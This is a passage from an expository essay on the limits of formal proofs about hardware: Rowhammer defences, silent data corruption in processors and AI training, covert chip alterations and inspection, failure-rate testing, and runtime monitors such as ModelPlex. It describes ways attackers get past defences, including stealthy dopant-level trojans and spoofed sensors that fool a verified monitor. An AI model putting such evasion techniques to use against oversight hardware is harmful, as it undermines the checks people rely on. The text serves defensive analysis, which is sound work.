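A row outside the table has never had more activations since the last reset than the spare count. So every row is in the table by the time it reaches 1,500 activations, and the controller can refresh the row's neighbours at every multiple of 1,500. The bound of 2,999 follows as before. But the controller has to search all 416 entries at every activation, which is the main reason manufacturers haven't adopted the method in full.

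A cheaper defence, which Kim and colleagues proposed in 2014, has no counters. After each activation, the controller refreshes the neighbouring rows with a small probability, here 1/150. A bit can flip only if 3,000 activations on each side all escape selection, which has probability

(149/150)⁶⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 4 × 10⁻¹⁸

An attacker can try many times, but Taneja and Qureshi chose the probability so that repeated attempts would cause only about one failure per bank in 10,000 years. Another premise of this proof is that the attacker cannot predict the controller's random numbers.

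Combining two secure defences can produce an insecure one. Microsoft's Azure Cobalt 200 processor uses a small table of counters and switches to random refreshes when the table overflows. Taneja and Qureshi point out that the security argument for each method assumes that, when the method starts, a row has had no activations since its neighbours were last refreshed. When the processor switches back to counting, a row may already have had hundreds. They estimate that an attacker who exploited the switches could cause a failure in about a second, compared with 13 years for random refreshes alone. The gap in the argument exists whatever the processor's exact settings are, but the estimate relies on guesses about those settings because Microsoft has not published them.

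These proofs are arguments about whole numbers that a proof assistant could easily check. All the physics is in the premises about threshold, distance and refresh, none of which is a law of physics.

### Rows held open

The threshold premise accounts for the number of activations but not how long each one lasts. Researchers usually measured the threshold with each row open for the shortest time the standard allows, which is 36 nanoseconds in *RowPress Vulnerability in Modern DRAM Chips* (2024). *RowPress* (2023) reported that, in tests of 164 chips, keeping rows open longer reduced the number of activations needed to flip a bit by a factor of 10 to 100, and in extreme cases a single activation was enough. The mechanism also differs from Rowhammer's, because the charge leaks while the neighbouring row is open.

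According to *ImPress* (2024), holding a row open for 7.8 microseconds at a time reduces the number of activations needed to flip a bit by an average factor of 18. If the same factor applied to the chip in the example, a bit could flip after about 167 activations, which would take 1.3 milliseconds. The counter would still be far below 1,500, so the defence would do nothing.

The earlier proofs remained valid, but their threshold premise was true only of rows that close quickly. Designers can repair the proofs by making the controller close every row within a fixed time, although *ImPress* found that a short limit significantly slows programs that read long runs of neighbouring data. Taneja and Qureshi leave RowPress out of their analysis because a controller can handle it this way. Alternatively, the defence can count one long opening as several short ones. This requires a measurement of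 how many short openings disturb neighbouring rows as much as one long opening, and an assumption about how different kinds of disturbance add up. Researchers are still finding new kinds. *ScaleDisturb* (2026), for instance, uses uneven timing to increase the disturbance.

The distance premise has also failed. Google researchers reported in 2021 that activating a row can flip bits two rows away. Refreshing a row also activates it, so a defence disturbs the rows just beyond the ones it protects, and a proof has to include those activations too. In 2025 another group reported an effect called ColumnDisturb, which spreads along the bitlines and can reach thousands of rows, so a defence that refreshes only the nearest rows cannot protect the others.

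### Thresholds that change between measurements

The repairs for RowPress still assume that someone can measure the threshold. Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues (2025), in *Variable Read Disturbance*, measured it 100,000 times for one row in each module or chip they tested, and 1,000 times for many other rows. The results for every row varied over time, in no pattern they could find. The most variable row flipped after 3,242 activations of each neighbour in one test and after 11,498 in another.

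Suppose a designer measures that row once, gets 8,000, and sets the counter limit to 4,000. The defence correctly keeps every row below 8,000 activations, but a bit could flip after 3,242.

Testing each row more times helps, but not enough. In one row the lowest value appeared only after 94,467 measurements. Repeating that many tests on every row of a single bank would take about 29 days, and the next test might still give a lower result. Olgun and colleagues suspected that charge traps cause the variation by filling and emptying at random, but they had no device-level evidence.

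For proofs, this is a more serious problem than RowPress. A proof can be extended to cover long openings once people know about them, but no number of measurements can establish that a row will never flip below a given threshold. The designer can still choose a lower value, as the latch designer chose 500 N/m. Olgun and colleagues concluded that a margin of more than 10 per cent, combined with error correction, could prevent these flips, but they could not guarantee it. Larger margins slow the computer because the defence has to refresh rows more often. With one random-refresh defence, a 50 per cent margin slowed it by 45 per cent.

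To examine how large the margin should be, members of the same group measured each of nearly 318,000 rows in 212 chips 1,000 times (Olgun, Bostancı and colleagues, 2026, *DiscoRD*). The lowest threshold in a bank varied by up to 21 per cent between measurements. The memory standard doesn't specify thresholds and manufacturers don't disclose them, so anyone who builds a computer has to test the chips. *DiscoRD* states that no method of finding a chip's true minimum threshold is absolutely reliable.

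They therefore estimated how often errors would get past both the refreshes and the error correction. If a program constantly worked every row up to the measured threshold, the worst module would have such an error about every 14,200 hours, or 20 months. Checking the memory every 65 hours, and giving a large margin to any row in which a bit had flipped, lengthened the interval to 18.4 million hours, or about 2,100 years. Error correction works like the monitor that Ammann recommended, since a corrected flip shows that the threshold premise is false for that row. But the estimate depends on conditions such as temperature. Heating one module from 50 to 80 °C made errors about 12 times as frequent.

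### Omohundro's physical model of a memory chip

In the online discussion, Omohundro called the existing defences against Rowhammer "fairly hacky". He thought a full solution would probably need a formal model of the chip's electromagnetic and material physics. The model might provably identify every harmful pattern of memory use, and software could then provably translate programs into equivalent versions that avoid them.

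Researchers already simulate the physics of DRAM cells, but *Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* found that earlier simulations disagreed with measurements of real chips in several ways. For example, they predicted that when both neighbouring rows are in use, 1s would turn into 0s but 0s would hardly ever turn into 1s. In real chips both happen, and 0s turn into 1s after fewer activations. The paper's 2026 simulations matched the measurements only after the researchers put charge traps in particular places and chose a suitable density for another kind of trap deeper in the silicon. They also calibrated the transistor's current against a manufacturer's data.

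The amounts of charge involved are very small. The simulated cell has a capacitance of 10 femtofarads and counts as failed when its voltage changes by 0.1 volts. That corresponds to

10⁻¹⁴ × 0.1 / (1.6 × 10⁻¹⁹) ≈ 6,200 electrons

If a bit flips after 3,000 activations of each neighbouring row, the cell has gained or lost only about two electrons each time both rows were activated. A proof would have to bound this leakage very accurately, because an error of a factor of two would roughly halve or double the predicted number of activations needed to flip the bit.

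To predict the thresholds of a particular chip, a model would need to know at least:

- the shape, materials and impurities of its cells, including variations from manufacturing
- which addresses correspond to which physical rows, a mapping that manufacturers keep secret
- the positions and densities of the traps around each cell, of which a 16-gigabit chip has about 17 billion
- the temperature, the voltages and how long each row stays open

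No practical test could locate the traps around every cell of a chip without breaking the chip. Even a complete map might give only the probability of a bit flip, if traps fill and empty at random as Olgun and colleagues suspect. A designer could instead assume the worst arrangement of traps that the factory might produce. The resulting bound would be sound if that assumption were true, but it might be so pessimistic that ordinary programs would exceed it. The assumption would also need evidence from measurements of manufactured chips.

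*Demystifying DRAM Read Disturbance* concludes that testing real chips remains critical. A physical model can improve that testing by helping engineers choose which conditions to try, and it may help them design cells that leak less. These aims are more realistic than producing a complete list of harmful patterns.

Translating programs is more feasible if the list is replaced by a simple limit, such as 1,400 activations of any row in 32 milliseconds. A tool could add delays to a program and prove that the program stays within the limit. The proof would need a model of how the controller orders requests and a model of the caches, since accessing data already in a cache doesn't require opening a row. It would also have to cover everything else running on the computer, because two programs that each stay within the limit could exceed it together. An attacker would skip the translation unless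 the hardware ran only programs that came with such a proof.

Counting activations in the memory chip or its controller avoids most of these difficulties, because the counter counts every activation, whichever program caused it. Engineers can verify the counting circuit with the methods they use for processors, and set its limit some margin below the measured thresholds.

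## Whether a particular chip matches its verified design

Suppose engineers had finished every proof described so far, from the transistor equations up to the instruction set, and a laboratory received a DNA synthesiser with its proof. Dickson asked how the laboratory could tell that the proof describes the machine it received. The factory might have made a mistake, or somebody might have added a back door. He thought a complete inspection might be impossible in practice. It would mean taking the machine apart with full access to its designs, and that access would create its own security risks. People who use an AI system over the internet can't inspect it at all. Dickson concluded that any guarantee about a physical system would need intensive and continuous physical inspection.

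Cohn had already argued that a proof only relates one description to another. Dickson's question is more practical because answering it requires evidence about one machine, and the evidence needed depends on what might be wrong with that machine. A chip may have a manufacturing defect or have worn out, a stray particle may have flipped one of its bits, or someone may have deliberately altered it. Defects, wear and stray particles occur independently of what the proof covers, but a person altering a chip can read the proof and choose a change that it doesn't cover.

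### Processors that miscalculate without warning

Most software relies on the assumption that a broken processor stops working. *Cores that don't count* (Hochschild, Turner and colleagues, 2021) reported that some of Google's processors kept running and occasionally gave wrong answers. Engineers call this silent data corruption because the system doesn't report an error. Google found a few "mercurial" cores (a core is the part of a processor that executes instructions) per several thousand machines, but did not publish exact rates.

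Google found these cores by checking the results of calculations, but a faulty core can pass such a check. SRE Weekly's *Issue #273*, a newsletter for engineers who run large online services, highlighted a core that always made the same mistake with AES, a standard cipher. Its decryption error exactly undid its encryption error, so data it both encrypted and decrypted came back intact, while any other core that decrypted the data got gibberish.

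Engineers at Meta also reported in 2021 that they had tested hundreds of thousands of machines and found hundreds of faulty processors. One of these calculated the whole-number part of 1.1⁵³ as 0 instead of 156. A program used the result as the size of a file, so it treated the file as empty and left it out of its output.

In *Understanding Silent Data Corruptions in a Large Production CPU Population*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues at Alibaba (2023) studied more than a million processors and questioned what they called the classical assumption that processors work as designed. The usual estimate in published studies from large data-centre companies is about one faulty device per thousand. According to Computer Architecture Today, a blog for researchers in the field, manufacturers aim for 100 defective parts per million in commercial chips and close to none in chips for cars. The observed rate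 is about ten times the commercial target.

The results also depend on how people test the chips. Meta (2022) compared short tests that run alongside a machine's normal work with longer tests that run when the machine is out of service. The short tests found 70 per cent of the faults within 15 days, while the longer tests might take six months to find those same faults. Only the longer tests could detect the other 30 per cent.

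### Defects that depend on what the chip did before

A proof about a processor usually treats addition or multiplication as a function, so the same inputs always give the same output. A tester who accepted this assumption would try each instruction on many inputs and look for wrong answers. Vavelidou, Fuller and colleagues (2026) found in *ITHICA* that the defects most likely to escape factory tests violate the assumption. On a chip with such a defect, an instruction can give the right answer and then, a moment later, a wrong answer for the same inputs.

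They illustrated this with a simulated processor in which they forced one wire permanently high. That wire indicates when a number is ready for use. Their test program loads a number from memory and multiplies it by another number, twice. The first multiplication starts before the number has arrived, so it uses zero instead and gives a wrong answer. By the second, the number has arrived and the answer is right. The fault was present throughout, but it affected the result only when a multiplication started before the number had arrived.

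Vavelidou and her colleagues used this behaviour to find defective servers. Their tool takes an ordinary program, makes it perform many of its instructions twice and compares the results. They ran such programs on more than 3,000 of Google's servers, most of them quarantined for suspicious behaviour, and detected 100 defective ones. In one group of defective servers, both copies of the instruction gave wrong but different results in 24 per cent of the detected errors.

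That group originally had 20 servers, each of which had failed at least one earlier test. Vavelidou and colleagues tested each for more than 2,000 hours, and six showed no errors. Of the defective servers they analysed, only one failed when a test used a single instruction on its own. The rest failed only on longer sequences, in some cases whole programs. A buyer who tests every instruction of a verified processor separately could therefore miss most defects of this kind.

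Chips can also fail as they age. Some weak chips pass the factory's tests but start to fail within weeks or months, while other chips wear out gradually as electrical stress changes their transistors. Designers leave margins of voltage and speed for normal wear, as the latch designer did for a softening spring. Inspecting a chip on the day of delivery reveals little about either kind of failure, so Dickson was right to ask for continuous inspection.

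### Errors in AI training

Training a large AI model occupies thousands of chips for weeks or months, so even rare faults are likely to affect it. Google's Gemini team estimated in 2023 that silent data corruption could affect its training every one to two weeks (Xia, Xu and colleagues, *TrainSDC*, 2026). Ordinary breakdowns are far more common. Meta's training of Llama 3 on 16,384 GPUs had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, according to *Unix Tools and the FITO Category Mistake* (2026). Operators notice these interruptions and can restart from a saved copy, but a silent error can become part of the model without anyone noticing.

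Engineers usually monitor training through the loss, which measures how badly the model predicts its training data. *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025) found that when models were trained on machines with real faults, their loss stayed similar to that of fault-free training, but their parameters drifted away from the correct values.

Xia and colleagues looked for the calculations in which errors do lasting damage. They trained two small language models and, at 1 per cent of the training steps, flipped bits in 100,000 numbers at a time. Errors in many parts of the model caused a large jump in the loss that later faded. Errors in the queries and keys, which determine how much each word in a text affects the others, left the loss furthest from its correct value at the end. These errors hardly changed the loss at first, so someone watching for sudden jumps would miss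 them.

The usual remedy is to repeat calculations. In *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026) repeat the latest training step whenever an update looks harmful. Xia and colleagues always calculate the queries and keys twice and compare compact fingerprints of the results. This double calculation and their other protections together slowed training by 1.65 to 6.76 per cent.

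These errors matter for proofs about a trained model as well as for the model's quality. A proof that a training program follows some rule assumes that the chips execute every step correctly, which is probably false over a long run on thousands of chips. A proof about the finished parameters avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on how training produced them, but it still assumes that the chips running the model calculate correctly.

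### Cosmic rays

Neutrons from cosmic rays, and particles from traces of radioactive material in a chip's packaging, can leave enough charge in a circuit to flip a bit without damaging the chip. Robert Baumann, an engineer at Texas Instruments, estimated in 2005 that an advanced chip without protection could easily have more than 50,000 such errors per billion hours, or about one every 2.3 years. At that rate, a data centre with 100,000 such chips would have one every 12 minutes.

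Designers can include these errors in a proof. For example, they can easily prove that error-correcting memory recovers the original word if at most one bit has flipped. This environment premise is much more believable than the premise that bits never flip, but it assumes that flips are accidental, like those caused by cosmic rays. An attacker can flip several bits at once with a laser or by repeatedly accessing neighbouring memory rows.

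### Alterations that inspectors can miss

Many companies design chips but send the layouts to someone else's factory. A dishonest employee there could change the layout after the designers have finished their proofs, which would still hold for the original design.

In 2013 Georg Becker and colleagues showed that changing only the dopants (the impurities in the silicon) of a few transistors could sabotage a circuit. Every wire and every transistor's outline would remain as designed, so an ordinary microscope image of the altered chip would match the layout. In one of their examples, a random-number generator became predictable to the attacker but still passed its built-in test and standard statistical tests. The following year Takeshi Sugawara and colleagues found that an electron microscope could reveal such changes if the chip was suitably prepared. Whether an inspection would find the alteration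 therefore depends on which physical property the inspector measures.

Tegmark and Omohundro discuss a different attack, in which someone hides a capacitor in the chip. Each time a rarely used instruction runs, it adds a little charge to the capacitor, and enough charge opens a back door. Ordinary tests are unlikely to run that instruction often enough. A proof about 0s and 1s doesn't cover this attack either, because the original design doesn't contain the capacitor and the digital model has no variable for a slowly growing charge.

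They suggest protecting the factory and tracking each chip after it leaves. They also call for "Design for Transparency", which means building hardware so that available sensors are guaranteed to reveal any physical change above a certain size. This goal is sensible because it replaces the claim that nobody has altered a chip with one that engineers can test, by altering some chips and checking whether the sensors detect the changes.

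Tegmark and Omohundro would like proofs that a device detects every physically possible attack after delivery, using sensors for quantities such as temperature, pressure, acceleration and electromagnetic fields. They would compare several sensors, since an attacker might deceive one. They recognise that an attacker can easily disable a device that destroys its own keys or parts when disturbed. Nobody could list every way to disturb a chip, so a proof for a specified class of attacks, such as any drop in the supply voltage below a given level, is more realistic.

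### Comparing a chip with its layout

In *Red Team vs. Blue Team* (2023), Puschner, Moos and colleagues tested how well inspectors can find altered logic. They had four chips, from manufacturing generations labelled 90, 65, 40 and 28 nanometres, and the original layouts. They couldn't alter the finished chips, so one team instead made ten changes at random positions in each layout. Compared with the changed layout, each real chip appeared to have four additional logic cells, such as NAND gates, and six replaced ones.

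The other team did not know where the changes were. It milled and etched away the silicon from the back of each chip, photographed the lowest layers with an electron microscope and aligned the thousands of images with the layout. To find added cells, its software looked for electrical contacts in places where the layout had only filler. To find replaced cells, it compared each cell with a reference image of the type named in the layout. Puschner and colleagues reported these results:

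| Generation | Cells | Changes found | False alarms | Time to take images |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 nm | 453,850 | 10 of 10 | 136 | about 34 hours |
| 65 nm | 571,060 | 10 of 10 | 6 | about 23 hours |
| 40 nm | 917,819 | 10 of 10 | 15 | about 53 hours |
| 28 nm | 1,467,851 | 7 of 10 | 360 | about 36 hours |

All three missed changes were replacements on the 28-nanometre chip. About one in 6,600 cells raised a false alarm, few enough for someone to check by hand. Some of the false alarms came from dust and debris. Ruhr University Bochum's *Detecting manipulations in microchips* reports that the researchers expect better results from a clean room, a specialised microscope and improved algorithms.

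The results are encouraging for small chips from older factories, but they don't apply directly to the processors that run large AI models. The 28-nanometre images covered about one square millimetre. NVIDIA's H100, a GPU widely used for AI, is 814 square millimetres and has much smaller features. Even at the same speed per square millimetre, one microscope would need about three and a half years to image it. The secure chip in Tegmark and Omohundro's scheme could be much smaller, which is a good reason to put the safety checks there. The comparison also covered only the choice and position of logic cells, not the wiring in the layers above, and it would probably miss a change to the dopants alone.

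Newer methods can show finer detail. In 2024, researchers at the Paul Scherrer Institute in Switzerland used X-rays to image part of a commercial chip in three dimensions at a resolution of 4 nanometres, but the sample was only a few micrometres across.

A more basic problem is that milling and etching destroy the chip, so the inspector can learn about the remaining chips only by assuming they are like the one destroyed. A single good inspection would catch someone who altered every chip in a batch, but a careful attacker might alter only 1 per cent of them. An inspector would then have to pick 299 chips at random to have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one altered chip, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is about 0.05. At the average of 40 hours per chip for imaging and analysis, this would occupy one microscope for about 16 months. Sampling would be almost useless if the attacker altered only the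 chip bound for one laboratory.

### What testing without failures can establish

Testing leaves the chip intact and can detect faults without anyone knowing their cause. Suppose devices fail independently at a constant average rate λ per hour. The probability of seeing no failures in a total of T device-hours is

e^(−λT)

If λ were as high as 3/T, the probability of seeing no failures in T hours would be e⁻³, or about 5 per cent. So after a test of T hours with no failures, the tester can state with 95 per cent confidence that the rate is below about 3/T. This is a weak bound. For each of the six servers that showed no errors in 2,000 hours, it is 0.0015 per hour, which still allows an average of one failure every 670 hours.

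Aircraft regulations commonly require that a catastrophic failure happen less than once in a billion hours. To support that figure by testing alone, engineers would need about 3 billion failure-free hours, or some 340,000 device-years. Ricky Butler and George Finelli pointed out in 1993 that such tests are infeasible for life-critical software. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion that year. They also showed that someone who starts with no useful information about a system's failure rate, and then sees it run for T hours without failure, can give it only about an even chance of running another T hours without failure.

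Mass production makes 3 billion hours of testing easier to reach, because a million chips running at once accumulate them in about four months. But the formula assumes a constant failure rate, and four months of testing can't reveal parts that wear out after five years. The formula also assumes that failures are independent, but a million chips with the same design mistake will all fail on the same input.

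The bound also applies only if the test inputs resemble those in actual use. Suppose someone has altered a chip so that it accepts a forged signature whenever it receives a particular 128-bit number. Engineers test copies of the chip for 3 billion hours in total, giving each copy a billion random inputs per second. They try about 10²² of the 3.4 × 10³⁸ possible inputs, so the chance that they hit the right number is about 3 in 10¹⁷. They can correctly report a tiny failure rate for random inputs, but the attacker, who knows the number, can make the chip fail on the first attempt.

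A proof about the design covers all 3.4 × 10³⁸ inputs, but the altered chip no longer has that design. Adding the test results to the proof doesn't help, because the tests give no reason to think the chip matches the design on the one input that matters. That evidence has to come from another source, such as imaging the chip or controlling the factory.

### Redundancy and independent faults

Engineers can claim failure rates far lower than they could ever test if they build a system from several parts and calculate how often enough of them fail together. In lectures in 1952, the mathematician John von Neumann explained how to make a reliable machine from unreliable components by using several copies and taking a majority vote. Let three copies each give a wrong answer, 0 instead of 1 or the reverse, with probability p. If their errors are independent, the probability that at least two are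 wrong is

3p² − 2p³

If p is one in a thousand, this is about three in a million. The circuit that counts the votes can also fail, and von Neumann's analysis accounted for that.

Now suppose a tenth of the errors have a common cause, such as a dip in the power supply, and affect all three copies at once. These shared errors alone make the majority wrong about 1 time in 10,000, more than 30 times as often as the formula gives. Adding more copies doesn't help, because the common cause affects them too.

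In 1986 John Knight and Nancy Leveson reported an experiment that tested the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. Programmers at two universities separately wrote 27 versions of the same program, and each version ran on a million test cases. Several versions failed on the same cases far more often than independence would predict, partly because different people made mistakes on the same difficult parts of the problem.

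Repeating a calculation on the same chip catches some faults more reliably than others. Two cosmic rays are very unlikely to cause the same error in both runs. Xia and colleagues designed their protection for faults that affect only a single calculation, and they assume that such a fault won't corrupt both runs identically. A permanent defect may or may not give the same wrong answer twice. Vavelidou and colleagues found many that gave a different wrong answer the second time, but other checks caught six servers that their repeated instructions missed, possibly because those servers made the same mistake every time. Google's faulty AES core passed its own check for a similar reason, and checking its output on a second core would have exposed the fault.

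A second chip gives little protection against a dishonest factory if it comes from the same production line, since both chips can contain the same alteration. Buying the two chips from different manufacturers is better. This arrangement suits proof checking because a proof checker is simple enough to run on almost any processor. The DNA synthesiser could likewise have two signature-checking chips from unrelated factories, with its valves wired to open only when both chips accept the signature. An attacker would then have to alter both chips or find a weakness they share. The designer would still have to protect the valves and the wires that lead to them.

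## Aircraft collision avoidance and checking the model in operation

An engineer who can't inspect every part of a machine can still watch what it does. Researchers who work on aircraft, trains and robots have taken this approach furthest, because the behaviour they care about is motion, which a few equations describe and ordinary sensors measure. They first prove that a model of the machine is safe. They then use the model to derive a test that a computer can run during operation to detect when the machine stops behaving as the model allows.

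### Proofs that include motion

A hybrid system combines digital control with continuous motion. An autopilot, for example, makes decisions at separate moments, and between them the aircraft moves according to differential equations. Differential dynamic logic, which the computer scientist André Platzer developed, describes both in one short program. The program can set a variable, test a condition, choose freely between options, or let variables change according to a differential equation for any length of time. A typical safety theorem has the form

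start conditions → [(control; motion)*] no collision

The star means that control and motion repeat any number of times. The square brackets mean that "no collision" holds after every possible run of the program inside them. If the program may choose any acceleration within some limits, the theorem covers every controller and driver that stays within those limits.

The usual proof relies on an invariant, a statement that is true at the start, stays true through each round of control and motion, and rules out a collision. The theorem prover KeYmaera and its successor, KeYmaera X, check the steps. *Overview of Logical Foundations of Cyber-Physical Systems* (2019) lists ground robots, railway systems and the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X among the applications.

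### A safe region for one advisory

Large aircraft carry a system called TCAS, which the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) decided to develop after a series of mid-air collisions in the 1970s. ACAS X is the FAA's design for a successor to TCAS. It estimates the positions of nearby aircraft and, if necessary, gives the pilot an advisory such as "climb at 1,500 feet per minute or more". It is meant to prevent near mid-air collisions, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

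ACAS X chooses advisories from a table of scores. Its designers computed the scores using an optimisation that penalises near collisions heavily and unnecessary alerts lightly. The table divides the possible encounters into about 29 million regions, and *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021) estimates that a direct proof would have to consider at least half a trillion cases. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues therefore left the table out of the proof. For each advisory they worked out a safe region, a set of positions and speeds from which a pilot who follows the advisory cannot have a near collision. They proved the regions correct in KeYmaera and then compared them with the table.

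A simple case shows how to calculate such a region. Two aircraft fly level toward each other, 10,500 feet apart and closing at 800 feet per second. One pilot receives an advisory to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second) and reacts at once. The model assumes an upward acceleration of at least a quarter of gravity, or about 8 feet per second squared.

1. The intruder (the other aircraft) comes within 500 feet horizontally after 10,000 / 800 = 12.5 seconds.
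2. At a steady 25 feet per second, the climbing aircraft would gain 312.5 feet in that time. It loses 25² / (2 × 8) ≈ 39 feet of this while it gathers speed, so it gains at least 273 feet.
3. It has to be more than 100 feet above the intruder by then, so the intruder must start less than 173 feet above it.

A pilot who climbs faster than the advisory requires only ends up higher, so the same limit covers every way of following the advisory. The general version allows any starting speeds and distances. Jeannin and colleagues proved that encounters at other horizontal angles reduce to the head-on case.

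The result is sensitive to what the pilot does. ACAS X's designers assume that a pilot may take up to 5 seconds to respond to this advisory. If the aircraft stays level during the delay, the limit falls from 173 feet to 48. In the model, the pilot may also do the wrong thing before responding, typically accelerating at up to half of gravity. A pilot who pushed downwards that hard for 5 seconds and then followed the advisory would still be about 575 feet below the starting altitude when the intruder arrived. A pilot who pushed down less hard might meet an intruder at the original altitude, so the advisory would no longer guarantee safety there.

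The physics in this proof is kinematics, the description of motion without its causes. Height changes at a rate equal to vertical speed, and vertical speed changes at a rate equal to vertical acceleration. These equations are little more than definitions of speed and acceleration. Mass, lift and Newton's second law don't appear in the proof. A device premise is that the aircraft can accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity. The environment premises are that the pilot obeys within 5 seconds, that both aircraft keep a constant horizontal velocity, and that the intruder keeps a constant vertical speed.

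People sometimes violate these premises about the environment. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen, Germany, after one crew followed an air traffic control instruction to descend instead of a TCAS advisory to climb. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that their restrictions on the aircraft's paths weaken the guarantee. The 2021 work on ACAS X relaxes those restrictions by treating an encounter as a game in which several actors make independent decisions. This covers an intruder that changes course, though such a proof still has to assume a limit on how sharply the intruder can turn or climb.

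### Comparing the proof with the real tables

Jeannin and colleagues checked the July 2014 version of the table on 4,461,600 head-on encounters. In 44,306 of them, about 1 per cent, the table's advisory did not meet the conditions for safety. In 11,524 of these cases the aircraft were already too close for any advisory to work, but in the other 32,782 a different advisory would have been provably safe.

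In one example, an aircraft is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and an intruder 600 feet above it is descending at 1,500. They will pass each other in 20 seconds. If both keep these rates, the climbing aircraft will be about 560 feet above the intruder by then. The table's advisory is "do not climb". A pilot who obeys by levelling off gains another 68 feet, and the intruder passes 32 feet overhead.

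ACAS X's designers objected that many such cases were false alarms. The system tries not to disturb pilots, so it often begins with a mild advisory and strengthens it later if the danger grows. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016) responded in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories* by adding a second kind of region, in which an advisory is acceptable if a later one can still prevent a near collision. They checked all 648 billion encounters stored in the next version of the table, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. Depending on the delays and accelerations they assumed, between 32 million and 899 million encounters, or at most about 0.14 per cent of the total, failed the new condition although a better advisory existed.

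These failures are more serious. In one, an aircraft is descending at 2,000 feet per minute and an intruder 300 feet above it is descending at 3,000. The table's advisory is to keep descending. ACAS X can request a descent of at most 2,500 feet per minute, which is too slow to escape. By the time the pilot could respond to a second advisory, it would also be too late to climb. An immediate advisory to climb, or not to descend, would have kept the aircraft apart.

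The proof was therefore useful to engineers even though it described only a model. Jeannin and colleagues sent the ACAS X team encounters to use as tests, and the team had already found some of the same problems by simulation. An encounter that fails the conditions isn't always dangerous, because the conditions are sufficient for safety but not necessary. Passing the check doesn't prove that ACAS X is safe either, because the check assumed perfect knowledge of both aircraft's positions and covered only the encounters stored in the table, while the real system interpolates between them. Jeannin and colleagues call the check a thorough test rather than a verification.

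The proof remains useful when the table changes, because its parameters are symbols rather than fixed numbers. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026) reuses it to show how engineers can rewrite a verified model and carry its safety proof over to the new version. In the ACAS X example, the rewrite replaces a condition about every future moment with an equivalent set of inequalities, which are much quicker to evaluate.

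### Testing the model on a braking vehicle

The theorem does not cover a flight on which the pilot takes 8 seconds to respond. Mitsch and Platzer (2016) address this general weakness of proofs about models in *ModelPlex*. Their method, also called ModelPlex, turns a verified model into a test on measurements. Ammann had recommended monitoring a model's predictions as a precaution. Mitsch and Platzer show how to derive what the monitor should check, and prove what follows when the check succeeds.

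Suppose a vehicle is d metres from a wall and driving towards it at v metres per second. At least every 0.1 seconds, a controller chooses an acceleration a, anywhere from −5 (full braking) to 2 metres per second squared.

The designer first proves the model safe. Under full braking, v² − 10d never changes, because its rate of change is 2v × (−5) − 10 × (−v) = 0. So if v² is at most 10d when braking starts, the vehicle stops by the time it reaches the wall. This inequality is the invariant. The controller may choose any acceleration in the range if the inequality will still hold 0.1 seconds later, and otherwise it must brake. At 10 metres per second, full acceleration for 0.1 seconds covers 1.01 metres and raises the speed to 10.2, from which the vehicle needs 10.40 metres to stop. The controller must therefore brake unless the wall is at least 11.41 metres away.

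The designer then derives the test. Let d₁ and v₁ be one pair of readings, and d₂ and v₂ the next pair, t seconds later. The theorem prover starts from the statement that some run of the model leads from the first pair to the second, and simplifies it to arithmetic:

- 0 ≤ t ≤ 0.1
- a = −5, or a is between −5 and 2 and the wall was far enough away
- v₂ = v₁ + at, and v₂ is not negative
- d₂ = d₁ − v₁t − at²/2

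If the vehicle starts in a state that satisfies the invariant and every pair of readings passes, the model allows each step, and the journey so far is a possible run of the model. The safety theorem covers all such runs, so it covers this one even if nobody knows whether the vehicle will always obey the model.

Suppose the readings are 12 metres and 10 metres per second, and the controller chooses full acceleration. The test allows this because the vehicle needs only 11.41 metres. After 0.1 seconds the model predicts 10.99 metres and 10.2 metres per second, and the sensor readings match. If the controller tries to accelerate again, the test fails because the vehicle would need 11.85 metres and has only 10.99. The monitor rejects the command before it reaches the motor and applies the brakes instead. The controller can therefore be untrusted software, even a neural network.

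Monitoring the safety property directly, by checking that the vehicle hasn't hit the wall, would be simpler, but that check would fail only when it was too late to act.

### What remains to be assumed

Now suppose the road is icy and the brakes provide only 2 metres per second squared. After 0.1 seconds of braking, the speed should be 9.7 metres per second under the model, but the sensor reads 10.0. The monitor detects at once that the model is wrong, but its fallback is to brake, and with such weak braking the vehicle now needs 25 metres to stop. It has less than 10, so it will hit the wall at almost 8 metres per second.

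Mitsch and Platzer add a prediction monitor to deal with this. Before each command takes effect, the monitor checks whether the vehicle would stay safe even if its motion differed from the model by up to a fixed bound. A designer who allows for braking as weak as 2 metres per second squared would keep the vehicle 25 metres from the wall at this speed. They accept that no guarantee is possible if reality can be arbitrarily far from the model. The bound is therefore another premise about the vehicle and the road, like the minimum stiffness of the latch's spring.

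Sensor readings also contain errors, so a practical test needs some tolerance, and the proof has to include the same tolerance. Suppose the monitor accepts any speed within 0.1 metres per second of its prediction, and the brakes provide 4.5 metres per second squared instead of 5. Each prediction starts from the previous reading, so each new reading differs from its prediction by only 0.05 metres per second and passes the test. But the vehicle needs 11.56 metres to stop from 10.2 metres per second, and only 10.99 metres are available. A proof that allowed for braking as weak as 4 metres per second squared would have made the vehicle brake sooner. *Verified Runtime Validation for Partially Observable Hybrid Systems* (2018) extends ModelPlex to build such uncertainty into the monitor.

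The proof still assumes bounds on the sensors' errors, and an attacker may violate them. Someone who controls both sensors can supply readings that follow the model while the vehicle drives into the wall. Independent sensors make this harder, but the proof can't establish that the sensors are independent.

The monitor also can't detect what happens between readings, during which a vehicle moving at 10 metres per second travels a metre. If engineers know the greatest force that could act on the vehicle, they can rule out large unexpected changes in its motion over that interval. Assuming such a limit is reasonable for a car, but less so for something light in a strong wind. Finally, the processor has to run the test correctly and on time, and a faulty one may report success when the test has failed.

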